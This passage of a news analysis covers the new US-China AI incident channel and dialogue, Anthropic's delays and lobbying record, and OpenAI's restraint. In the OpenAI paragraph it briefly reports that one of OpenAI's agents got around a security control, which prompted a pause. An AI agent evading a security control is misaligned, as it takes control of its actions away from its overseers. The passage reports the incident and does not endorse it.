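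The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. After a summit in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's official statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency, but it sets no limits, so there is nothing to verify. It falls far short of what Anthropic had urged on its rivals earlier in the year, which CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes as a "multilateral regime of AI arms control".

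### Whether the companies have changed

Anthropic had seen no sense in unilateral commitments, but since February it has delayed a flagship model, held back releases and limited how soon it uses new models for research, all without a promise from any rival. Amodei says no safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic can reverse these decisions, however, and it made them weeks after announcing that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

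OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was its September pause, which came after one of its agents got around a security control. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI says that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Publishing its perplexity figures is a smaller step, but OpenAI took it without being forced to by an accident, and the figures are useful to competitors.

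Anthropic's lobbying record is less flattering. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but points out that Anthropic has so far supported only one federal AI bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Both provisions contradict Amodei's own principles.

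Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice. He suggests an easy way to prove him wrong, which is for someone to write the bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.
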